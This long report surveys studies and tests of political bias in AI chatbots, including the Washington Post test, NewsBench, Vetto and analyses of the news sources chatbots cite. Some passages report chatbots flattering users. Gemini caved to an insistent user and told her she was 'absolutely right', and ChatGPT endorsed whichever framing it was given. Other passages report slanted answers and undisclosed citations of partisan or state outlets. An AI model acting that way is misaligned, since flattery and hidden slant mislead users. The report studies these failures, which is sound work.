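The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' answers to the same questions represented their view. They also voted on at least ten statements that other participants had written. An algorithm sorted people who voted alike into groups, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the people in that group gave its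 answer an average rating of at least 4. Its score was the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions.

On gun control, for example, the votes produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer satisfied only the 61% of people who wanted stricter laws and the 5% who held one of the mixed positions. It would cover two of the six viewpoints and score 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a score weighted by group size, which would give this answer 0.66. Anthropic's paired prompts would allow for two positions on the same subject.

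The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. Combining all eight answers to each question raised the score to only 0.69, so nearly a third of the viewpoints had no answer that represented them. On the weighted score, a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and seven of the eight real models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes the threshold of 4 harder to reach.

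Fifteen of the questions came from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, so the two studies can be compared directly for seven models. The models that people had judged more slanted tended to represent more viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance about one time in three, so it doesn't establish a trade-off between neutrality and breadth. Still, the two don't always go together. OpenAI's o4-mini was the second most slanted model in the earlier study but covered the most viewpoints on the shared questions. A model can also look neutral by giving a single vague, centrist answer that few people would recognise as their own.

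The coverage score depends on participants' ratings of how well an answer represented their perspective, and some of them probably gave a 4 or 5 only when the answer agreed with them. An answer that gave every view one fair sentence might get a 3 from each group and score zero. The definition of a reasonable view also includes any view that large parts of the population hold, so a popular factual error could count as reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions about values.

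### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked newer models the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The Post used each company's API, the connection software developers use, and told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then read every answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

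OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It favoured abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts the left-only share for the other models at 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still fewer than its left-leaning ones. Arya's result is surprising because it had given conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings researchers' quizzes.

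The Post asked each question five times to check that the answers were stable, and used a small OpenAI model to categorize the repeated answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the reporter applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that the categories were right.

Google said it designs Gemini to give balanced answers and couldn't reproduce the few one-sided ones. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI, which has a content partnership with the Post, said after publication that it builds ChatGPT to be objective by default and couldn't replicate the findings.

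*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reports that a blogger replicated the Post's results on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed the test's restrictions one at a time. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
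| Rerun with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Anthropic's complaint about space therefore seems justified, since a model limited to 30 words often uses them all on one argument. The blogger was puzzled that the rest of the system prompt also mattered, and tested its sentences separately. The most likely cause was an instruction not to give "the essay" a title, which may have led the models to write an essay defending one position, although the differences were within the margin of error.

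The last row depends on what counts as a fringe question. The blogger kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one, which seems to have removed 11 of the 30 questions. The rule is sensible, but it defines a live debate by the views of the two parties' voters, and another tester might have defined it differently.

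Giving both sides was also a weak test of neutrality. The blogger had two newer models score the answers again, this time for whether they showed any preference. Excluding the fringe questions, 81% of GPT-5.5's answers contained arguments from both sides, yet 73% leaned at least slightly left, compared with 30% of Claude's. The blogger concluded that the Post had greatly exaggerated a real tendency. That seems right for GPT-5.5, which still leaned left after every change to the test. Claude's lean was much smaller, and it seriously considered conservative arguments in all of its answers.

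### The question about conquest

One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini was the only one of the six models to give an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the American economy.

The Post scored an answer that argued only against conquest as left-leaning and an answer that gave both sides as balanced. But most Republicans don't want to conquer other countries for their resources, as the blogger pointed out, and international law forbids it. The Post therefore counted Gemini as balanced for presenting a position with very little support as one of two sides, which is false balance or close to it. A 30-word answer with one argument for each side has hardly any room to add that few people support conquest.

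The blogger lists other questions like this from the Post's set, on whether Russia is an ally, whether to ban labour unions and whether America needs authoritarian government. Merely rejecting authoritarian government added to a model's left-wing total.

Gemini's answer has some merit. A user may want to know the argument for an unpopular idea, and giving an argument is different from endorsing it. Annexing Greenland was a fringe idea in American politics until President Trump took it up, and a voter who hears politicians discuss it could reasonably ask an assistant for the case in favor. But the assistant is then letting politicians decide what belongs in the debate, as W. Lance Bennett found the press did in its coverage of Nicaragua.

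The conquest question doesn't explain Gemini's lead. If the Post had left it out, Gemini would still have given both sides on 27 of 29 questions (93%). The flaw matters more for anyone who uses such a score as a target, because a company could reach 100% by training its model to find two sides to every question, including those on which nearly everybody agrees.

### NewsBench and its panel

Forum AI, a company whose founders include former journalists, published a much larger test in May 2026. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, the company put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other news topics to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and collected 12,542 answers. It checked each answer for accuracy, neutrality and the quality of its sources.

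Language models scored the answers after Forum AI had calibrated them to a bipartisan network of experts, including former cabinet officials, congressional leaders, economists and journalists. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how the experts rated real answers and explained their reasoning, and how the staff revised the criteria wherever the experts interpreted them differently. The staff then calibrated the models to the experts' ratings and reasoning until the models matched the expert consensus 86% of the time.

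Almost a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times. Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. On election questions, all of Claude's one-sided failures leaned left, as did 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right.

These ratios give the direction of the failures but not their number. A chatbot with 17 slanted answers and one with 1,700 could both have a ratio of 16 to 1, so ChatGPT's higher ratio doesn't by itself show that it is more biased than Gemini.

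Two prompts about voter ID laws show how the judges applied the neutrality standard. One stated that the laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. Grok took the conservative side both times, and ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without endorsing either, and passed. ChatGPT's opposite failures would cancel out in a count of left-leaning and right-leaning answers, and might even look even-handed in a test that only measures whether both sides got equal help. But each user would have thought that the assistant shared their opinion.

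The main finding was that 90% of the answers about elections had a factual error, a partisan lean, a poor choice of source or some combination of these. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% contained a factual error. So more than half of the election answers must have been factually correct but failed on neutrality or sources, where the verdict depends more on the judges' standards.

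Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* calls the selection of experts "arguably the most consequential" design choice. A panel of former cabinet officials and congressional leaders from both parties knows the arguments made in Washington very well, but it might be less alert to positions that neither party's leadership has taken up, such as leaving the minimum wage to local policymakers.

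It is also uncertain how well a model can stand in for human judges. Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often diverge from those of ordinary Americans. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict their participants' ratings, and it was off by 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the average of each person's ratings of the other answers was off by 0.70. The model did better at ranking the eight systems, but it predicted the highest score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which participants had ranked seventh. Forum AI's model judges had much more training for the task, and Forum AI says they far outperform ordinary models at matching its experts. However, a panel of different experts might have wanted different verdicts.

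### Where the chatbots in NewsBench got their evidence

About 15% of answers in NewsBench cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. On foreign policy questions the share was 35%, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. Most of these outlets were Chinese or Russian, and a smaller number were Iranian.

Citing a state outlet can be reasonable. Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, may be the best source for someone who asks what that government has announced, though a simple count treats that link like any other. But Forum AI also found citations without that justification. Claude cited Global Times, a nationalist Chinese tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. ChatGPT cited the same paper on the genocide of the Uighurs, which the Chinese government denies, and cited the Russian outlet RT to explain why the American left criticises Trump. State outlets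 are generally free to read, so assistants may be citing them in place of newspapers behind paywalls, but Forum AI didn't test this.

Commercial sources were even more common. More than 45% of the answers cited at least one retailer, bank, consulting firm or similar business, and the figure was 74% for Grok and 56% for ChatGPT. When Forum AI asked about liberals' views of gun regulations, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an ammunition retailer that calls its blog the "Resistance Library". Better answers to the same question used polls by Pew and Gallup.

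The gun shop shows how a neutral baseline can go wrong without anyone intending it. The shop's page presumably matched the search terms, and the model used it. Probably nobody at Anthropic decided that an ammunition dealer is an ordinary source on what liberals think.

In NewsBench, good sources didn't guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's, 25% of Gemini's and 43% of Grok's. ChatGPT was the most accurate but had the most lopsided ratio of left to right failures. A different assistant came first in each part of the test.

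### Why Grok leaned left in one test and right in another

A third test shows how much a chatbot's ranking can depend on what testers ask it to do. Vetto, a company that tests AI models, ran political conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which another model played an opinionated user who kept pressing for agreement. Four AI models then judged whether the assistant had stayed neutral, using up to 11 checks per conversation. Vetto and the Post tested the same versions of four models and ranked Grok, Claude and ChatGPT in the same order, but they disagreed sharply about Gemini.

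| Chatbot | The Post: left-leaning arguments only | NewsBench: direction of neutrality failures | Vetto: checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 16 left to 1 right | 34% |
| Claude | 43% | 13 left to 1 right | 57% |
| Gemini | 7% | 5 left to 1 right | 30% |
| Grok | 40% | 4 right to 1 left | 72% |

Gemini came first in the Post's test and last in Vetto's. It gave competing policies similar coverage when a user asked for a comparison, but it changed its answers under pressure. In one conversation, a nurse insisted that the economy had been better under Joe Biden than under Trump. Gemini first answered that there was no universally accepted answer, but by its twelfth turn it told her she was absolutely right. Grok changed its answers far less often. Both rankings could be correct, because the Post measured whether a short answer contained two sides, while Vetto measured whether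 a model could resist an insistent user.

The Post and NewsBench both measured left and right, so their conflicting results need a different explanation. One possible explanation is that they judged answers differently. The Post's reporter looked for phrases that supported either side, whereas Forum AI's judges assessed whether the whole answer took a side. An answer that gave both arguments but clearly preferred the conservative one would count as balanced in the Post's test and as a rightward failure in NewsBench. This could account for some of Grok's answers, but not for the 40% that contained only left-leaning arguments.

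The choice of questions could explain those results. Grok's 40% is 12 answers out of 30, and the blogger's rule removed about 11 questions as fringe. If Grok rejected conquest, authoritarian government and a ban on unions, as most of the other models did, much of its left-wing total would be opinions that most conservatives share. The blogger didn't rerun the test on Grok, so this is a guess. Grok's lean also varies by topic. The Post found that it took an exclusively conservative position on transgender rights, and The Decoder noted that Musk holds the same position. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. Grok would score as more conservative on a test with many questions about those subjects than on one about taxes and health care.

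Answer length probably matters less here. Removing the word limit made GPT-5.5 and Claude include both sides more often, and it might do the same for Grok. But extra length would only reduce a left lean, not produce a right one.

A difference in Grok's version is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Post tested Grok 4.3 in June, while Forum AI collected its answers over several months before May and may have tested an older version. Version changes would have to explain a lot, though, because Americans judged Grok left-leaning in 2025, NewsBench put it on the right in the spring of 2026, the Post put it on the left in June, and another test put it firmly on the right in October.

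Differences in web search fit this pattern better. Grok cited web pages and leaned right in both NewsBench and the October test. In the two tests that found a left lean, the models apparently answered from training alone.

Convovo, a design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, ran the October test. It asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 midterm races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers (97%) and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). Each model also refused more than 300 times.

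Grok relied heavily on conservative material in these answers. Its searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of them and the website of the campaign group Turning Point Action for 23%, along with nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). In a larger follow-up, Convovo turned off search and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. In 441 of the 479 races, Grok then refused all three times it was asked to choose; GPT did so in 43.

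The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't cleanly isolate the effect of either. But having the names should have made it easier for Grok to choose, and it almost always refused, which suggests that it had been willing to pick anyone because of search. Search doesn't push every model to the right, since GPT also searched and chose Democrats. The effect probably depends on which pages each company's system finds and how heavily the model relies on them. Begeek also reports that the researchers found that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions they hadn't written, which may have affected its choices.

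The decisive test would be to ask one version of Grok the same set of ordinary political questions with search on and then with search off, but nobody has done this yet. Until somebody does, the most likely account is that training gave Grok much the same mild left lean as its competitors, and that its searches and xAI's adjustments on a few favourite subjects pull it to the right. The version with search is the relevant one for people who ask Grok about the news.

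Convovo's percentages are a weaker guide to ordinary use. OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and Convovo found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. The test shows which option the models pick when forced to choose, but most people who ask about an election will never see that answer.

### Whether looking neutral is enough

Hall argues that contested political questions have no correct answer to measure bias against, so the best available standard is what the public perceives. In his view, companies shouldn't grade themselves, and governments or a few executives shouldn't impose their own idea of the middle. Democrats and Republicans agreed more than one might expect about the direction of the slant, and both preferred answers without it. Public perception is a good standard for a question such as whether to keep the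 death penalty, and probably a better one than a company's own reference answers.

Outside testing works less well when readers respond to how an answer sounds. The instruction to be neutral made the models use more words like "complex", and people trusted the results more. Some of those answers added real arguments from the other side, but an assistant could also earn a neutral rating by sounding thoughtful and taking no position. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 gave answers like this, which GPT-5 graded as passing and Claude graded as failing.

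Perception is also a poor guide when the facts favour one side. Hall gives the example of a user who asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk posting memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the judgement to the user. Google quickly fixed the answer. Hall wants models to be neutral where values conflict and to speak plainly where the evidence is overwhelming, but admits that it is very hard to tell the two cases apart. He and his colleagues chose questions that facts alone can't settle, so their results don't show how people would rate a plain statement of fact that one party dislikes.

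On the minimum wage, an assistant would need to pass the test on both kinds of answer at once. Suppose it reported that most economists in a survey opposed a minimum of $25 an hour, then set out the arguments about fairness evenly. Supporters of the increase might well see a slant in the survey report, and they would be partly right if the survey was poor. The assistant could get a better rating by leaving out the survey, but its users would know less.

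Readers can also judge only what they are shown, and few Americans would notice if an answer about the minimum wage left out the Danish system of union bargaining. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' method would catch that omission only if enough of their American participants had thought of the Danish system themselves.

The public's idea of neutral also changes when the parties change their positions. The LessWrong blogger recalls that before Trump, most Republicans were proud to cite the evidence that tariffs do harm. The same sceptical answer about tariffs from a model could have seemed conservative in 2014 and left-leaning in 2026.

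## Counts of the news sources that assistants cite

The pages an assistant finds can tilt its answers, as Grok's choices of candidate suggested, so some researchers count the links in answers instead of judging the text. This spares them from deciding whether a paragraph sounds liberal, but they still have to decide which outlets are liberal and what mix of outlets a neutral assistant would cite.

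### How to score an outlet by its audience

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a platform where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. The conversations took place between March and May 2025 and involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The percentages describe the models used then, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

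Of the 366,087 links in the answers, 32,865 (9%) led to news outlets. Yang's list of news outlets is broad and includes the sports network ESPN, the health site Healthline and the film site Screen Rant. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, diet, sport and comics, and few were about politics.

Yang took scores for the outlets' political lean from an earlier dataset, built by matching more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their American voter registration records. Scores range from near −1 for sites shared mostly by Democrats to near +1 for sites shared mostly by Republicans. Yang called an outlet left-leaning if it scored below −0.33, right-leaning if it scored above 0.33, and centre if it fell in between.

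These scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of an outlet's articles, which is their main advantage. Yang reports that they also agree well with the ratings of organisations such as AllSides. But they measure who shares an outlet's links, not what it publishes. A Democrat who posts a Fox News article to make fun of it moves Fox's score slightly to the left. If Republicans stopped sharing a newspaper's articles, its score would move left even if its coverage stayed the same.

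The cut-offs divide the scale into three equal lengths, so the boundary at 0.33 is arbitrary. For example, NPR falls in the centre, while PBS, the other national public broadcaster in the United States, counts as left-leaning.

### Where the citations went

More than a third of the news citations from OpenAI's models went to two news agencies, Reuters (22.8%) and the Associated Press (12.2%). Google's models spread their citations more widely, and their most cited news source, the large Indian site Indiatimes, accounted for 4.3%. Perplexity's most cited news source was the BBC, at 3.2%.

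Yang also measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every outlet receives the same number of citations and close to 1 if one outlet receives nearly all of them. OpenAI scored 0.83, Perplexity 0.77 and Google 0.69. Perplexity's most-cited outlets received a smaller share of its citations than Google's did, but Perplexity scored higher because it cited 1,430 different news outlets, many of them only once or twice.

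Relying on news agencies probably affects an assistant's wording too. Agencies sell the same copy to newspapers of every political leaning, so they have a commercial reason to choose wording that few customers will object to. An assistant that draws heavily on the Associated Press is likely to pick up its word choices, such as "anti-abortion", along with its facts.

Models from the same company cited very similar outlets, while models from different companies overlapped much less. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Perplexity will therefore get news from a different set of outlets, perhaps without noticing.

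| Company | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | Left-leaning citations for each right-leaning one | Share of the 20 most cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 48 | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 33 | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 20 | 28.5% |

The text of Yang's paper gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the rows add up to 100% only in the order used here.

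### What a fair mix would be

OpenAI's models cited news outlets 7,643 times. Based on the percentages in the table, roughly 6,500 of those citations went to centre outlets, 1,100 to left-leaning ones and just over 20 to right-leaning ones.

OpenAI's citations were the least evenly split between left and right of the three companies', with 48 left-leaning citations for each right-leaning one. But OpenAI also had the smallest left-leaning share and the largest centre share, so it would rank first for someone who wants an assistant to avoid partisan outlets.

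Yang describes the overall pattern as a "pronounced liberal bias", partly because left-leaning and centre outlets together received over 98% of the citations. That sum isn't very good evidence, since adding centre outlets to right-leaning ones also gives a large share, 85.5% of OpenAI's citations. Comparing left-leaning outlets directly with right-leaning ones gives much stronger evidence.

Another standard is audience size. If right-leaning outlets had a tenth of Americans' online news reading, an assistant that cited outlets in proportion to their readership would have cited them about 760 times, while OpenAI cited them 20 times. Even with 3% of the reading, they would have received about 230 citations, so OpenAI fails this test unless right-leaning outlets have almost no readers. By the same standard, Reuters is cited too often. Most people read its reporting in other publications and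 seldom visit its site, so its readership could hardly justify 22.8% of citations.

OpenAI's news sources rate very well for reliability. Yang used scores that combine the judgements of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, with those of fact-checkers and academics. Of OpenAI's citations to outlets with a score, 96.2% went to high-quality ones, compared with 92.2% for Google and 89.7% for Perplexity. The scores are less helpful outside the English-speaking countries they mostly cover. About a fifth of the news citations went to outlets without a score, and Indiatimes, the outlet Google cited most, counted as low-quality.

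Another useful comparison is with ordinary search engines, which assistants usually rely on. Yang describes an experiment in which Jaidka and Furniturewala put more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to an AI search tool built on GPT-4o. The AI tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News but returned more low-quality pages. By this standard, the lean of AI search is not new, and some of it may come from the search results it uses.

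Yang tried to separate the effect of the systems from that of the users' questions by comparing 9,098 answers to English questions while holding constant the topic, the type of request, the user's country and other features. For an American asking Perplexity for a recommendation, with the other features set to zero, Yang estimated 18.5% left-leaning news and 2.5% right-leaning. Differences between the companies were small compared with that gap, and Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the systems.

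That may be right, but these features together explained only 12% of the variation in the left-leaning share and 6% in the right-leaning share. The data also included few political questions, so the analysis is weak evidence of what the models would cite on abortion or the minimum wage.

Users don't seem to care much about the political lean or quality of the news outlets an assistant cites. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither had a detectable effect on the choice, though users tended to pick the longer answer. A company that changed its mix of sources would probably hear very little about it from users.

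### When the New York Times counts as centre

Yang's cut-offs put the New York Times, CNN and The Guardian in the political centre. Many American conservatives would find this absurd, and British readers of any party would be surprised to see The Guardian there.

Counting The Guardian, the New York Times and CNN as left-leaning changes the totals only modestly. OpenAI's models gave The Guardian 0.6% of their news citations and the other two no more than 0.4% each, so their left-leaning share would rise from 14.5% to at most 15.9%. Perplexity cited the New York Times and CNN more often, so its left-leaning share would rise from 23.6% to about 27%.

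How the news agencies are classified matters much more. Some conservative critics consider the Associated Press left-leaning, and counting it that way would put OpenAI's left-leaning share at nearly 27%. Adding Reuters would bring it to almost half. Whether OpenAI's sources lean left therefore depends mainly on how one classifies these two agencies, whose reports most newspapers treat as plain fact.

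The centre also includes outlets that most people would place on the right, such as the *Daily Mail* and *The Wall Street Journal*, whose opinion pages are firmly conservative. If an assistant replaced every link to *The Guardian* with a link to the *Mail*, Yang's left and right totals would stay the same. The *Journal* isn't among OpenAI's 20 most cited outlets, so counting it as right-leaning would raise OpenAI's right-leaning share from 0.3% to 0.7% at most.

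Foreign outlets are a bigger problem for the left-leaning category. The scores are based on American Twitter users, and the few who share Spanish or Chinese sites are probably unusual in other ways. Among OpenAI's 20 most cited outlets, the left-leaning ones are *El País*, The Atlantic, *Le Monde*, the website Know Your Meme and RBC, a Russian business news site. Together they account for 6.1% of OpenAI's news citations. The Atlantic, the only American news magazine among them, accounts for 1.5%. On Google's list, the left-leaning outlets are Al Jazeera, the Chinese portal Sina, *The Hindu* and PBS.

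So a good part of the apparent liberal slant in the top 20 is foreign news, some of it cited in answers to people outside the United States. Foreign news in the top 20 can't explain the whole left-leaning share, because more than half of OpenAI's came from outlets below the top 20. Right-leaning outlets also remain scarce under any of these changes.

### The Guardian and the BBC in Britain

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank that describes its aims as progressive, made a smaller count in the UK, where people know the newspapers' politics well. IPPR reports in *Revealed* (2026) that it turned off personalisation, put 100 randomly generated news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results), and analysed more than 2,500 links.

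ChatGPT used The Guardian most, in 58% of its answers, followed by Reuters, The Independent and the Financial Times. Among right-leaning outlets, The Telegraph appeared in 4% of answers, GB News in 3%, The Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. Gemini also used The Guardian most, in 53% of its answers.

By the American audience scores, the four sources ChatGPT cites most are all centrist. A British conservative would see the country's best-known left-leaning newspaper cited in more than half of the answers and the right-leaning Telegraph in one in 25. The British perspective seems more informative here, because British users judge whether an answer is fair with British politics in mind.

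Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, although IPPR calls it the UK's most popular and trusted news outlet. AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of queries and Perplexity for 36%.

The sample is only 100 queries, so The Guardian's true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 67%, and the difference between The Telegraph's 4% and GB News's 3% is too small to be meaningful. IPPR's headline claim that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC is based on three answers. The BBC's absence from all 100 ChatGPT answers is more convincing. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, since AI Overviews used the BBC in 32 of 61 answers.

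As in OpenAI's American figures, one source could dominate. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that on average 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single brand, which was about four times as prominent as the next one. Even a very good newspaper chooses what to emphasize, and if it supplies a third of the links, those choices can become the assistant's default view of the news.

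### Licences and blocked crawlers

IPPR attributes much of the unevenness to agreements between publishers and AI companies. The Guardian has licensed its journalism to OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies away from its content.

A rough before-and-after comparison supports this. For the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT's responses change*, a writer asked ChatGPT for the headlines from several news sites that were blocking OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects web pages. ChatGPT couldn't fetch headlines from the BBC or The Guardian, and in place of the BBC's it suggested the broadcaster's hourly radio bulletin and a site that compares news outlets. The Guardian later signed its agreement with OpenAI and became ChatGPT's main British source, while the BBC kept its block and no longer appeared among ChatGPT's sources.

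A publisher could use a setting called Google-Extended to keep its pages out of Gemini and still appear in Google Search, which supplies AI Overviews. In an analysis that Press Gazette reported, the BBC was among the publishers blocking every AI crawler, including Google-Extended. That fits its absence from Gemini and its prominence in AI Overviews. A general opinion at Google about the BBC's reliability or politics can't easily explain the difference, because Google runs both products.

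Blocking an assistant's crawlers doesn't always stop it from citing a site. Tobitt points out that Perplexity cited the BBC in more than a third of its answers even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. The BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action in 2025 for using its content without permission.

OpenAI's American citations also seem to result at least partly from licensing. Most of the ten outlets that its models cited most often in Yang's data, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Time and The Atlantic, belong to publishers that already had agreements with OpenAI. This gives some support to the Media Research Center's complaint about OpenAI's contracts with left-leaning outlets.

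But a licence doesn't guarantee citations. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI covers both The Wall Street Journal and The Sun, yet the Journal didn't reach OpenAI's top 20 and The Sun appeared in only one of ChatGPT's 100 British answers. Either the system ranked them low for other reasons or the agreements differ in ways the companies haven't published. The Guardian also has the advantage of being free to read.

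According to Press Gazette, 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one crawler that collects training text, and 71% block crawlers that fetch pages for live answers. Publishers have good reason to block them, since people who read an assistant's summary of an article may not visit the site. But the outlets that block are often the ones that spend most on reporting. Campaign groups and state broadcasters want their messages to spread, so they have no reason to keep assistants out. Each new block therefore probably makes the pages that assistants can still read a little more partisan.

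Licensing could also leave out publishers too small to negotiate. Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* summarises the think tank's warning that local and smaller titles may lose out. An assistant's baseline account of a local dispute would then come from a national newspaper in London, or the assistant would have no account of it.

### Asking for trusted sources in Iceland

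A company could try to correct its assistant's mix of sources by telling the model which ones to prefer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works while Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but independent website at the University of Iceland, was preparing to answer voters' questions with Google's Gemini models. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union.

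Einarsson and colleagues generated 287 questions covering the public debate and had Gemini answer each one twice, once using an archive of articles that experts had written for the website between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the open web. For the web search, Gemini was instructed to prefer reputable and primary sources and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Five experts then reviewed a large share of the answers and flagged any source they considered unfit.

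Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%), nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles much less often, and only for being out of date. But the archive couldn't cover recent events, and Gemini often declined to answer from it, while the web nearly always had something on the subject.

Gemini did not cite RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of the 287 web answers. RÚV's absence resembles the BBC's, but here the service's operators had specifically asked for reputable sources.

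Einarsson and colleagues compared answers with and without a list of trusted websites in the system prompt. The list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. Some of the remaining 79% may also have been good sources, since no list could include every useful page. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about how much companies' written rules affect citations. OpenAI's general instruction to favour reliable sources is much vaguer than a list, and there is little reason to expect it to have a bigger effect on which pages its models choose.

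The experts also found that fluent, relevant answers were no more likely than clumsy ones to have sound sources, so readers can't judge the sources by the quality of the writing. The study covered one company's models and a language with about 370,000 speakers. The problem may be smaller in English, which has many more good pages to search.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Even in English, there can be few good pages about a single Senate race in Alaska. Assistants may then cite partisan lookalike sites, which imitate independent local news but exist to promote a party or candidate. Critics call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler. In June 2024 *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) reported that NewsGuard had identified at least 1,265 of them, more than the number of American newspaper sites.

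In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts tested how often chatbots cited partisan news sites in answers about the midterms, and wrote up the results for Politico. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

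| Chatbot | Share of answers citing a lookalike site | Answers out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

With 24 answers per chatbot, the difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the chatbots in the middle could easily change in another test.

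The 48.2% is also not an estimate for election questions in general, because the analysts asked about candidates and issues the partisan sites had covered. They explain this in the Politico article whose opening appears in SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). This was a sensible way to test whether a chatbot would use such a site when one was available, but a random sample of voters' questions would presumably have produced a much lower figure.

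NewsGuard sells source ratings, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and its own analysts ran the audit. Novaknown notes that Politico did not repeat the test independently. Anyone can still check the count by seeing whether a link leads to a particular site. NewsGuard's interest would matter more in the choice of sites and questions.

The Alaskan sites show how hard it is to recognise a lookalike by its name. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, a progressive publisher, and the Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, a real local news outlet unconnected to either, had to tell its readers that it wasn't associated with the Alaska Independent. When an assistant names the Alaska Independent as its source, the citation is accurate, but readers learn almost nothing from the name about who publishes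 it.

In 13 of the 168 answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text. Some of these answers also linked to other sources, but only below the summary.

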